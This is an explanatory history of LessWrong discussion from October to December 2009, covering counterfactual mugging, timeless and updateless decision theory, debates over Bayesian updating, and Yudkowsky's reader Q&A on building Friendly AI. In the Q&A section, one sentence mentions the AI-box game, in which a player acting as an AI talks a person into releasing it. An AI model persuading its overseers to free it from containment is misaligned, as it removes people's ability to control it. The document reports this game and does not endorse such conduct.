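# LessWrong from October to December 2009: decision theory, the Yudkowsky Q&A and the community after the Sequences

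## What is counterfactual mugging, and where did the debate stand by October 2009?

LessWrong is a group blog and forum about rationality, meaning how people ought to form beliefs and act on them. It opened in early 2009 and grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky had written since 2006. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main concern was Friendly AI, his term for an AI more capable than people that reliably acts for their good. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote what readers call the Sequences, a long series of linked essays on rationality and AI, most of them at a rate of one a day. He stopped posting regularly in summer 2009, and other writers kept the site going through the last quarter of the year.

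Several of those writers were working on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. People worried about advanced AI cared about the subject because an AI able to rewrite its own code might discard the decision rule its designers gave it, and they wanted to know which rule it would keep. Their favourite test case was a puzzle by Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor. MBlume (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, called the reaction to it "the biggest hornet's nest I've ever seen on LW".

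### The problem

Nesov (2009) posted the puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* on 19 March. It involves Omega, an imaginary being from many LessWrong thought experiments who is perfectly honest and a near-perfect predictor. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin and, because it landed tails, asks you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. Nothing else depends on your answer. The question is whether you pay.

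Before the toss this is an easy bet. A person disposed to refuse gets nothing whichever way the coin falls. A person disposed to pay loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 the other half:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

After the toss, the same person would lose $100 by paying and could no longer win the $10,000. Nesov asked whether paying at that point could be an example of "winning", a loaded word on a site whose members tended to judge a way of thinking by whether it got people what they wanted.

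Nesov ruled out several reasons for paying that would make the puzzle trivial. If you had heard of the game in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party agreeing to forfeit $1,000 if you refused Omega. After tails you would then be choosing between losing $100 and losing $1,000, and anyone would pay. Nesov therefore specified that you learn of the game only after the coin has landed. He also made the deal unique, because paying might benefit you in later rounds if Omega were coming back. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin lands both ways in different branches of reality, so a payer could think of the $100 as a transfer to another version of themselves who really collects $10,000. A postscript therefore makes the coin deterministic, so that it falls the same way in practically every branch and practically no version of you gets the money.

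One reader's everyday variant shows how much the ban on repetition matters. While you are out, a neighbour buys you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery for $100. The ticket loses, and the neighbour wants the $100 back. Some readers felt the debt was real. Others pointed out that you have to keep living next to the neighbour, so the payment is an investment in a friendship, the kind of reason Nesov had removed from his version.

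The structure of the problem was at least two years older than Nesov's post. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* quotes the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who in 2007 described the ideas of Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. In von Korff's version, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller may give a beggar a penny, and a god gives a gold coin only to someone who would have given the penny had a beggar come along instead. Von Korff's rule was to plan all your future decisions so as to maximise expected utility now, and then to stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. Paying Omega is the same answer, for much the same reason. Von Korff's version repeats daily, though, so it lacks the one-off loss that makes Nesov's so uncomfortable.

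### The money is simply lost

Many readers thought you should keep the $100, because the coin has already landed and paying gets you nothing. One commenter replied by imagining that the coin had landed heads instead, and that Omega had come to apologise for not giving you $10,000 because it had worked out that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then certainly wish you were someone who pays. The commenter argued that since both cases are equally likely before the toss, you should want to be someone who pays when asked, and so you should pay when Omega asks.

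Regret alone doesn't justify paying, as another reader noticed. If the amounts were swapped, Omega would ask for $10,000 when you lost the toss and give you $100 when you won, provided you were someone who would pay. A refuser who won the toss would miss out on $100 and might still wish to have been a payer. But the swapped bet is worth −$4,950 in advance, so nobody should want it. The case for paying in the original problem depends on weighing both outcomes at their odds before the toss, and the objector argues that those odds are out of date.

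MBlume tried to state the principle behind paying: take any action to which your past self would have precommitted, given perfect knowledge and your current preferences. MBlume then saw that perfect knowledge would include the coin landing tails, and a past self who knew that would have committed to nothing. A critic in the thread put the same point as a choice between two states of information. An agent who would want to be bound to pay before the toss would want not to be bound after learning the result. The agent is actually in the later state, and refusing to pay leaves it $100 richer. I think this is the crux of the problem, and most of the technical work that followed was an attempt to work out whether the earlier state should govern the choice, and why.

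Some readers argued that paying could have an ordinary payoff. If Omega predicts people by running perfect copies of them, you cannot tell whether you are the original or the copy, and if you are the copy, your answer decides whether the original collects $10,000. This argument works only if Omega runs such copies. In Nesov's text, Omega only has to be able to compute what you would do, and it could do that by checking which decision rule you follow, without running a copy of you.

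### A rival who rewards refusers

The commenter Caspian accepted the logic of commitment but applied it to a case that rewards refusal. In this case, No-mega, who is as trustworthy as Omega, asks for nothing. It predicts what you would have done if Omega had asked you for the $100 and you had never heard of No-mega. It gives $10,000 to people who would have refused and nothing to people who would have paid. If such a being is possible, resolving to pay Omega could lose you $10,000.

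The cost is easy to work out. Say that you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega, coin in hand, with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying Omega earns nothing from No-mega and an average of $4,950 from Omega. A policy of refusing earns $10,000 from No-mega and nothing from Omega. Paying is the better policy only if

4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p

which gives p < 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331. At even odds refusing wins comfortably, $5,000 to $2,475. A later commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* put the threshold at 9/29, about 0.310. The difference comes from simplified payoffs: the commenter used a gain of 10 and a loss of 1, which makes paying ten times as expensive relative to the prize.

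Defenders of paying replied that the problem stipulates that Omega has appeared. On their view, you resolve to pay the $100 only in the exact situation described, where Omega is in front of you and No-mega is a remote possibility. A critic objected that this reply takes account of Omega's arrival but ignores how the coin landed. Defenders answered that a policy fixed in advance can still prescribe different acts in different circumstances, and that seeing Omega is much more probable than seeing Omega with No-mega hidden nearby. This settles the puzzle as Nesov posed it, but leaves open what a person who has met neither being should resolve to do today, which does depend on p.

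### Three decision theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The philosopher Jim Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, wrote it as

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K)

where A is an act and each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about might depend on what the agent does. Take the value of the act under each hypothesis, weight it by the hypothesis's probability, and add. Once you know that the coin landed tails, every hypothesis with any probability left has the $10,000 already gone. Paying scores −$100, refusing scores $0, and a CDT agent refuses.

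The same agent, asked before the toss, would sign Nesov's contract. Yudkowsky had long disliked this feature of CDT. His essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* discusses an older puzzle in which Omega offers a clear box holding $1,000 and a closed box, which holds $1 million only if Omega predicted that you would take the closed box alone. CDT agents take both boxes, since the contents are already fixed, and usually get only $1,000. If an AI that followed CDT expected to meet such puzzles and could edit itself, it would switch to a different decision theory. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that was reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using it would have no reason to replace it.

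Yudkowsky's candidate was timeless decision theory (TDT), under which an agent chooses as if it determines the output of the abstract computation it carries out. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) explained the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. If you learn that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you know what the other shows, even though no signal has passed between them, because both results depend on the same mathematical fact. TDT adds such facts to the diagram of causes and effects that an agent uses to predict the world, and treats the agent's own decision as one of them. In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction and your choice are then outputs of the same computation, so a TDT agent takes only the closed box.

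This does not carry over to counterfactual mugging. In July 2009, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* gave a version with larger sums, in which Omega asks for $1,000 on heads and would have paid $1 million on tails. He thought the only reflectively consistent answer was "Yes", because an agent expecting many such problems would rewrite itself to pay. But he admitted, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." A TDT agent can treat its choice as settling Omega's prediction, but it already knows that the coin came up heads, so a favourable prediction no longer leads to any money. Yudkowsky saw that the agent had to decide as if it did not know how the coin had landed, but he had no good way to formalise this.

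His argument for paying also had a gap. It relies on an agent that expects to face such problems, whereas Nesov's deal comes once, without warning. The argument shows that a far-sighted agent would commit itself in advance to paying, but it does not by itself give an agent that made no such commitment a reason to pay once the coin has landed tails.

### Wei Dai's program

On 13 August, Wei Dai (2009) offered the missing formalism in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. LessWrong came to call the result updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent following UDT chooses the response to each possible observation that scores best by its original probabilities, without first updating on what it observed. Updating here means revising probabilities by Bayes' rule after an observation, which gives ruled-out possibilities a probability of zero.

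Dai's agent is a piece of code, S. It receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The agent regards the world as a larger program that calls S, and works out how that program would run for each output S might return given X. If it is unsure which program describes the world, it considers all the candidates, weighted by how much it cares about each. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

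For counterfactual mugging, the world is a short program that takes the result of the coin toss. Dai swaps Nesov's sides, so that heads is the losing one:

1. The agent starts with a balance of $100.
2. If the coin is heads, the program calls S with the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", the balance falls to zero.
3. If the coin is tails, the program calls Omega's prediction routine, which works out what S would return on the input "heads". If the prediction is "give $100", the balance rises by $10,000.
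4. The agent's score is the average of the two final balances, each with weight one half.

With a perfect predictor, the balances are as follows.

| | S pays on "heads" | S refuses on "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | $0 | $100 |
| Coin lands tails | $10,100 | $100 |
| Average | $5,050 | $100 |

The gap is $4,950, Nesov's original figure. When the agent receives the input "heads", it still counts both rows, because both depend on what S returns for "heads". It does not delete the tails row and rescale the rest, so it pays. Omega's predictions need not be perfect. Dai required only that paying make a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely, and with these sums an increase of more than one percentage point is enough.

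The economist Robin Hanson was among those who questioned dropping Bayes' rule. Dai answered part of this objection with a second program, in which an agent must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white. The agent's answer after seeing a red ball affects its score only in runs that begin with a red ball. Its best estimate of the probability that the next ball is red is therefore 4/9, as Bayes' rule would give. An updateless agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian when its present choice doesn't affect what happens in the possibilities it has ruled out, but in counterfactual mugging the choice does affect them.

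On 19 August, Yudkowsky wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems. Dai had acknowledged two large gaps in his proposal. The agent it describes relies on a "mathematical intuition" routine to estimate what follows from its outputs, and nobody knew how to write one. Nobody knew how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs, either.

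Another question was which probabilities count as the original ones. MBlume had raised it in July by replacing the coin with a marble, red or blue, hidden in an urn. Omega would give you 1,000 units of utility if the marble were red and asks for 1,000 if it is blue. You have studied the urn for years, your estimate has moved up and down, and a prediction market has tracked the colour throughout. With equal stakes, paying is worthwhile only if red was more likely than not, so whether to pay depends on the date from which you take the estimate. This difficulty is easy to miss with a fair coin, because one half is the obvious starting probability.

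### A digit of pi in place of the coin

On 5 September, Nesov (2009) replaced the coin with a digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega now tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, an even number, and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid in the even case. Before Omega told you the digit, you were under logical uncertainty, which means not knowing a mathematical fact that is already fixed. Nesov wanted to attack the intuition that a coin could have landed either way but a mathematical truth could not have been different. The two cases look alike to someone who hasn't done the calculation.

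The next digit is 5, and an agent is programmed to pay only if the digit is odd. Omega owes this agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The difficulty is that Omega can't predict this by running the agent's code as written, because the code would compute 5, an odd digit, and pay. Nesov's Omega instead replaces the test for oddness with "false" and runs the altered program. That program does not pay, so the agent gets nothing.

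A commenter replaced the digit of pi with the number 0 and asked how anyone could compute what you would do if 0 were odd. The commenter concluded that this question has no objective answer, and that the result depends on how someone happened to write Omega. What you would do if someone told you that the digit was odd does have a definite answer, since Omega need only feed that message into your code. Nesov replied that the difference was one of degree, because knowledge about a remote digit of pi is contained in one procedure, where it is easy to replace, while the evenness of 0 is part of everything a person knows about numbers. That reply explains why the counterfactual seems easier to construct for pi, but it gives no general method for deciding what to change.

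A March 2012 LessWrong post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, raised another problem. Suppose an AI cannot calculate the digit itself but can write a more powerful program to face Omega on its behalf. Deciding whether that program should pay amounts to deciding whether to take a bet on the digit at $10,000 to $100, and the AI would take it. The program must then pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. To be consistent in this way, an agent needs fixed starting probabilities for mathematical statements, including false ones, and the post left open what those could look like.

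Nesov was confident that an AI acting on human preferences ought to pay, but less sure about people. In the comments under *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, he said he had first favoured paying because UDT implied it, then refusing because he thought a human brain probably stops caring about an alternative once it has ruled it out. He ended up unsure how the brain treats such alternatives and inclined to trust UDT for the time being.

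## What did the decision-theory posts of late 2009 add?

The list of posts that link to *Counterfactual Mugging* has no top-level post from October to December 2009. LessWrong's writers spent that quarter examining the assumptions behind the puzzle instead. Yudkowsky's TDT is of little use to an agent until it knows which computation it carries out. Dai's UDT gives up Bayesian updating, so its supporters had to ask why anyone updates at all, and what a probability means to an agent that doesn't update.

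### Which program are you?

On 12 October, Robin Hanson objected that "there is no unique program that corresponds to any physical object". You can describe yourself as a program running on data, but you can draw the line between the two in a vast number of ways. At one extreme, your program is the laws of physics and your data is the arrangement of your particles. Everything else runs the same program, so you would choose as though you controlled every physical object. At the other extreme, your exact physical state is a program with no data, and you would choose as though you controlled only that state. Hanson concluded that Yudkowsky's advice could lead to many different decisions, depending on where you drew the line.

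Where you draw the line between program and data matters in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that Omega predicts your answer by checking which decision rule you follow, without simulating you in detail. If your program is the rule, and the news that you lost the toss is its data, then the same program produces both your answer and Omega's prediction, and you have a reason to pay. If your program is your exact physical state, Omega never ran it, and you lose that reason. If your program is the laws of physics, you are apparently also choosing how the coin lands. *Towards a New Decision Theory* avoids this difficulty by separating the code of Dai's agent from its input at the start, but people have no such built-in division.

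Yudkowsky replied at length in the comments. He conceded that TDT was "a solution-fragment rather than anything complete", and then wrote out the formula he had in mind:

argmax over A of Σ Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum runs over all outcomes O, and the box-arrow means "if this were so, that would follow". For each action A, the agent supposes that the formula's result is A, multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability it would then have, and adds up the results. It takes the action with the highest total. "This computation" refers to the formula itself, not the agent's whole brain, and so to the mathematical fact of which action scores best, which the agent doesn't yet know. TDT assumes that the agent makes its decisions by this formula.

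Yudkowsky used the example of a pocket calculator to show that the choice of description need not matter. If you type 3 + 3 and see a 6, you can take this as a fact about 3 + 3, as a fact about what a circuit of that design displays, or as proof that 3 + 3 is even. You may at first infer different things from each description about a second, similar calculator, but if your reasoning is sound, these inferences never contradict one another. You therefore don't have to decide which computation the calculator is really performing. Yudkowsky thought the same applied to agents, who need only ask what else would be true if the formula's result were A.

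He also addressed the case in which you seem to control physics. Unless you already knew that physical law ruled out one of your options, you couldn't learn anything about the law by supposing that you took an action. If you did know that, you would also know that you weren't going to take that option, and you could stop considering it.

A commenter replied with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The commenter asked whether a player whose opponent runs a similar but not identical program should see themselves as controlling both moves or only their own. Yudkowsky answered that a spectator who learned one player's move would have the same trouble working out the other's. He assigned this problem to a "magic module" for reasoning under logical uncertainty, which TDT needs and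 nobody knew how to build. Mathematicians seemed able to reason this way, since they accepted that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true.

Yudkowsky admitted that one difficulty did belong to TDT itself, and said he had noticed it only after reading Gary Drescher. If you see a copy of your decision process choose action A2 over A1, you can infer that A2 scored higher. When you only suppose that you choose A2, in order to evaluate it, you should still infer that your copies choose A2, but not that A2 scored higher. Otherwise, A2 would look best simply because you had considered it. Yudkowsky had two possible ways to separate these inferences. The agent could apply the supposition to other physical machines but not to its own reasoning about scores. Or it could order logical facts like causes and effects, with "A2 beats A1" before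 "the output is A2", so that changing the second would not change the first.

Other commenters proposed that a decision theory should take the split between program and data as an input, much as Bayesians take their starting probabilities. This works well for an AI, whose designers have usually made the split already. For people, one commenter suggested counting as program whatever you fully control and can hold constant throughout the problem. In a game, the program is a complete strategy memorised before play. For someone worried about procrastination, part of their own mind is program and the rest is data. Another commenter suggested counting as data whatever a crash dummy would also do in your place, such as speeding up as it falls off a cliff. These rules give sensible results in familiar cases, but the first requires you to know what you control, which is what Hanson was asking.

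Hanson's question also drew the complaint that it was nothing new, since CDT too needs a theory of identity to specify the agent's options. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that identified with both players would choose among four pairs of moves instead of two single moves. This is a fair point, but CDT needs much less. Once a CDT agent knows which body is its own, physics settles the rest. A TDT agent must also know which distant events depend on the same computation as its choice, and its answer to Newcomb's problem depends on that.

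Yudkowsky's reply works for an agent that actually computes his formula and reasons soundly about logical facts. People can at best approximate the formula. He said it was an open problem whether an agent that approximates the formula should reason about the formula or about its own approximation, so Hanson's question was still unanswered for people.

### Why update at all?

In November, Dai turned to the other assumption in *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*. Economists have derived Bayesian updating from a few conditions on how people's plans fit with their later choices. Two of these conditions bear on counterfactual mugging. Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan that looked best beforehand. Consequentialism, which here is unrelated to the moral theory of that name, means choosing based only on what can still happen. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information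 and Subjective Beliefs*, notes that both are compatible with expected utility and Bayesian updating, and that together they underlie backward induction, which solves a series of choices by starting from the last.

A little algebra shows why they usually agree. Suppose that you will see a coin land and must plan an act, a, for the case where it lands tails. The plan is worth

V(a) = P(heads) × u(heads, a) + P(tails) × u(tails, a)

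where u is the utility you end up with. Normally, what you would do on tails makes no difference to what happens on heads. The first term is then the same for every act, so the best plan is simply the one that does best on tails. You can give heads a probability of zero once you see tails, and you will still carry out your original plan.

In counterfactual mugging, the first term does change, because the $10,000 depends on what you would do on tails. Dynamic consistency now requires you to pay, while consequentialism requires you to refuse. UDT gives up consequentialism to keep dynamic consistency.

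A defender of updating could answer that the economists' derivations concern ordinary decision trees, in which your payoff on one branch doesn't depend on what you would do on another. In Omega's game it does, so you could accept both conditions everywhere else. This is a reasonable defence of updating in everyday life, but it gives you no argument for updating in Omega's game, which is the case in dispute.

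A related argument concerns the independence axiom, one of four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility. If you prefer gamble A to gamble B, the axiom requires you to prefer a mixture of A and some third gamble C to the same mixture of B and C. Dai has since recalled that a June 2009 discussion of this axiom contributed to UDT. He had pointed out that the axiom fails for indexical uncertainty (not knowing where, when or who you are), and Nesov had extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty.

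*On The Independence Axiom*, a later LessWrong essay, explains the connection through the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence. A common defense of independence is that violating it can turn you into a money pump, but this happens only to people who abandon their plans. They might pay a small fee before a coin toss to swap A for B, then another fee after the toss to swap back. Under Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, published in 1990, you pick the best plan for the whole decision tree and stick to it, so you turn down the second swap. According to the essay, research on UDT is converging on the same conclusion. Dai agreed that you could drop independence this way without becoming a money pump, but thought the essay made a poor case for doing so.

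Resolute choice, as McClennen describes it, means sticking to a plan made in advance. It therefore doesn't cover Nesov's victim, who made no plan, and Yudkowsky's argument from self-rewriting has the same gap.

In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, Stuart Armstrong (2009) replaced the axiom with two weaker conditions: you value a gamble with a narrow enough spread of results almost as much as receiving its average for certain, and you don't seek risk for its own sake. He proved that if you will face enough independent gambles with the same positive average and a limited spread, you must accept nearly all of them, much as an expected-utility maximiser would. The proof doesn't cover Nesov's deal because that deal comes only once.

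On 30 November, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Dai wrote that he had been asking whether people's lives add up in ethics the way possible worlds do in expected utility. In his thought experiment, Omega tells you that humanity lives in a simulation, with 100 identical copies running in step, and that the operators are short of money. They can keep one copy for certain, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way. Dai preferred the certain copy because extra identical copies seemed to him to add little value, and he said this looked like a case where lives don't add up that way.

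One reader suggested that the intuition might not be trustworthy, since it evolved among people who couldn't be copied. The reader argued that indifference between the two options would look more reasonable if Omega added that someone else was certain to keep another 50 copies running. This suggests that much of the safe option's appeal comes from avoiding the loss of the last copy, though it doesn't show that every copy counts in full.

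Another commenter's version of counterfactual mugging makes the issue matter for UDT. If you lose the coin toss, Omega asks you to destroy yourself; if you had won, it would have created 100 copies of you, too far away ever to affect you. An updateless agent needs to know what copies are worth before it can decide. If every copy counts in full, agreeing gains an average of 49.5 copies, but if identical copies add almost nothing, agreeing risks your life for almost no gain.

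### What the weights mean

UDT raised a puzzle about probability as soon as Dai proposed it. Yudkowsky described a coin toss that creates one person in a red room if it lands tails, and one person in a red room plus a googolplex of copies in green rooms if it lands heads. If you wake up in a red room and think of yourself as randomly chosen from the people created, you will be almost certain that the coin landed tails, because on heads you would almost surely have woken up in a green room. Yudkowsky noticed that Dai's agent would instead act as if the chance were 50%. Its response to seeing a red room affects one person whichever way the coin lands, so each outcome keeps its original weight of one half. He couldn't yet say what such an agent believes.

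On 10 December, Dai wrote that probabilities are weights on possible histories of the world. The next day, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he considered four accounts of what those weights are.

1. Only one possible world is real, and the weights are your beliefs about which one it is. Dai thought this was the mainstream view. But he found it arbitrary that one world should be real and the others not, and lucky that the real one contains life, since most possible worlds don't.
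2. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are your beliefs about which one you are in. Before you have observed anything, you seem to have no reason to favour one world over another, yet the weights can't all be equal.
3. Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. You know nothing about how worlds come to have different amounts of reality, so you can't work out the amounts.
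4. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are how much you care about each one. This is arbitrary too, but people may be entitled to arbitrary values.

Dai's main worry was that starting probabilities should represent total ignorance, but he could see no way to write them down without putting information in. One popular choice assumes that a universal computer, which can run any program, produced the history of the world from random input. This gives simple worlds more weight, but there are many universal computers, and someone has to pick one. He also didn't think it helped to say that evolution had built useful starting probabilities into our genes. He argued that, to the extent that we can trust them, evolution must have worked like a long process of Bayesian updating, which needs its own starting probabilities.

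He leaned towards the fourth account, partly because it fits UDT. On that account, someone who pays Omega after losing the toss still cares about the world where the coin fell the other way as much as they did before the toss. The prize is a hundred times the payment, so you should pay if you care about that world more than a hundredth as much as your own. Because Nesov's prize is so large, it is easy to miss how much the answer depends on caring about the two worlds equally. A commenter in a later thread described a version with a prize of $101, in which even a slight preference for your own world is enough to make you refuse.

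One reader thought the fourth account let people believe whatever they liked. If nothing makes one world the real one, you could put all the weight on worlds where everything goes your way. A defender answered that people don't have such preferences. If you wouldn't spend all your savings on lottery tickets even after being convinced that every possible world was real, you already care more about simple, orderly worlds than about worlds arranged for your benefit. The reader called this a good point, but added that wishing had never worked, and took this as evidence of living in one simple world.

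The defender's reply shows that most people's choices fit sensible weights, but it gives no reason for anyone with strange weights to change them. The problem is worse for an updateless agent, because an ordinary Bayesian with odd starting probabilities can usually correct them with enough evidence, while an updateless agent keeps judging its choices by them. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a later essay that builds partly on Dai's work, rejects several definitions of probability.

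### The dispute over paying since 2010

In April 2010, the user Benja2010 posted *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory*. If the title is right, an agent should pay Omega because it earlier decided to become the kind of agent who pays.

A later reply to Benja2010 argued for paying even if the colour of the sky replaces the coin. You have always seen a blue sky, so you could never have weighed up both outcomes and committed yourself beforehand. According to the reply, the people who would have grown up under a green sky exist only as mathematical possibilities, but they reason just as you do, and their decisions can still affect the real world when someone like Omega predicts them. If you conclude from your experiences that you are real and can ignore the alternatives, they will conclude the same, and real people may lose a great deal as a result.

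This persuades only those who care how things go in possibilities that never came about. One commenter didn't care, and said that for someone with such values, not updating is much the same as updating. It seems hard to argue that person out of this view, especially if Dai is right that the weights express what people care about. A November 2020 LessWrong post was titled *UDT might not pay a Counterfactual Mugger*. That is possible on Dai's account of the weights, since an updateless agent that cares too little about the other world will keep its $100.

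Academic philosophers have a more general reason to doubt that the odds before the toss should count. Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) reports in *Dynamic rationality* that most of his colleagues think rationality means fitting your beliefs to your present evidence. On their view, no rule ties your present beliefs to your earlier ones, except where the earlier ones are part of the evidence. That makes it hard to justify a rule that requires you to act on odds you no longer accept. Schwarz finds their view very implausible. Elsewhere, he describes a future self who merely executes an earlier plan instead of deciding on the basis of their own information and goals. Someone who pays Omega only because of a past commitment is in a similar position.

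The argument now extends to functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, defended FDT.

Much of the recent discussion among people sympathetic to UDT is about how far to take it. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* begins with the standard arguments that your beliefs at any one time should be consistent with one another. These arguments don't establish whether you should act on beliefs you held before you learned something. One suggestion is that an agent should honour the commitments it would have made when it came into existence, had it thought of them. An agent with limited computing power can't think through every possible deal at that point.

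Another proposal requires an agent to learn any particular fact eventually, no matter how long it ignores that fact in its decisions. Its proponent argued that real agents must discover what problem they are facing and that ordinary UDT doesn't guarantee they will. The proponent therefore called UDT's success with counterfactual mugging "somewhat imaginary". Someone replying to *in defense of open minded udt* doubted that learning was the real problem. This person thought philosophers still had to work out what the starting probabilities should be, and saw nothing wrong with how UDT handles repeated counterfactual muggings.

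A third suggestion is to update on the results of calculations but not on observations. An agent following this rule would pay when Omega tosses a coin, but refuse when Omega uses a digit of pi that the agent has calculated. The commenter who proposed the rule liked that it never rewards an agent for avoiding thought. Refusing would cost the agent money if Omega often used digits of pi, but the commenter doubted that such cases were common. The commenter also thought an agent expecting one could commit itself in advance, for instance by building another agent to play in its place.

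## What did readers ask Eliezer Yudkowsky, and what did he answer?

On 11 December 2009, Yudkowsky answered questions from LessWrong's readers on video. MichaelGR (2009) had suggested it on 29 October in *A Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer*, wanting to hear more from Yudkowsky than his online video debates allowed. Yudkowsky replied, "I'd do it." Several readers would have preferred text, which is quicker to take in, and one did not take part because the idea felt "too cultish".

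MichaelGR opened the question thread, *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, on 11 November. Each comment could contain only one question, so that readers could rank the questions by voting, and voting stayed open for at least a week. The thread drew more than 650 comments. Yudkowsky answered the top questions, except those he didn't want to discuss. MichaelGR published the answers as 30 videos in a post of the same name in January 2010. A volunteer's transcript, made in November 2011, is about 16,000 words long.

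The ranking favoured early questions. One reader complained that late questions had less time to gather votes, and that those with a slow start sank down the page, where fewer people would see them. Yudkowsky also chose not to answer some awkward questions. One asked how he had won the AI-box game, in which he played an AI trying to talk a person into letting it out. Another came from a reader with $1,000 to give, who asked why SIAI deserved it more than the SENS Foundation, which works against ageing. Yudkowsky regarded SENS as an ally and left that question to colleagues.

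The most important question left out of the videos was Robin Hanson's. He asked why most academic experts who had considered Yudkowsky's main arguments didn't accept them. Yudkowsky replied in the thread: "Who's considered my main arguments besides you?" Hanson pointed to a panel of AI researchers who, in an interim report, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI keeps making itself smarter. Yudkowsky assumed that the panel had made a snap judgment, and said he would take notice of anyone who broke the problem into parts and analysed them. Hanson answered that Yudkowsky had not set out his case compactly in a standard journal or asked the panellists for their reasons.

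Another reader observed that most scientists also reject cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them), which Hanson supports, and that few of them have looked into it. It's a fair point that expert disagreement means little when the experts haven't read the arguments. But it doesn't answer the question Hanson kept asking, which was how an outsider can tell whether a neglected idea is right.

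### A few people with a precise theory

SIAI meant to build a Friendly AI itself. In question 9, a reader asked whether Yudkowsky wanted a blueprint or only a guiding theory like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. He wanted a blueprint, but expected to need impractical theories along the way. His rule was to start with something precise and make it practical, and never to start with something imprecise and hope to make it precise later. He said researchers already had plenty of data on imprecise intelligences, including humans, but lacked the mathematics to explain it.

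He thought that people who imagined a country's worth of computers, or a new Manhattan Project, were only reacting to how hard the problem looked. "Size matters not, as Yoda says," he wrote. He also wanted the group to be small enough to contain no defector, because he expected that once the theory spread, someone would use it to throw together a simpler AI, with lower standards, that would destroy the world. Answering question 7, he said that saving the species came down, metaphorically, to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement", with everything else feeding into that.

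Question 12 asked whether rougher approaches had a future. Yudkowsky didn't think SIAI should spend its money on them. Many people were already writing rough AI programs, and he thought they rarely learned much about intelligence from them. His example of real insight was Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, which represent how causes and effects depend on one another. He considered the rough programs of 2009 too weak to be very dangerous, but said that the same random exploration would be a bad idea with more computing power and more sophisticated AI.

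He wanted precision because he was planning for an AI that would rewrite itself a billion times in succession. He gave no failure rate, but the arithmetic is severe. If each change independently has a probability p of ruining the AI, its chance of surviving n changes is

(1 − p)^n

With a billion changes, even a one-in-a-billion risk of failure each time leaves only about a 37% chance that none of them fails. Yudkowsky didn't demand perfection in everything, though. You can know that a program will produce only valid proofs without knowing how long it will take to find one.

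Several readers doubted that so few people could manage all this. One argued that SIAI couldn't afford the hardware, and that a group cut off from universities and industry would miss errors any outsider could spot. Yudkowsky answered, "And so the utter difference of working assumptions is revealed." He expected understanding to take the place of hardware. Another reader roughly calculated that if a $1.3 million supercomputer can simulate 10,000 neurons, a brain of 100 billion neurons would need ten million supercomputers, costing $13 trillion. That figure doesn't count against Yudkowsky's view, because it is the cost of a copy of the brain rather than a better design. The first reader's warning about errors is harder to dismiss, because Yudkowsky's plan required a handful of people to get a new science right with almost nobody checking their work.

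### Crunch time

In question 5, a reader asked whether Yudkowsky saw only two legitimate jobs for an intelligent person: working on AI and related issues, or getting rich on Wall Street and giving the money to SIAI or a similar cause. He said yes, with some adjustments. He called the present "crunch time for the entire human species" and compared it to the last hour of study before a final exam. He said a donor earning $500,000 a year might do better to live on $100,000 than on $50,000, because more people would follow the less austere example, and their donations could exceed the extra $50,000 the donor kept. He thought people gifted at the mathematics of AI should come to SIAI, which offered room and board to people who wanted to try the work for a month or so, while gifted bankers should stay in banking and donate.

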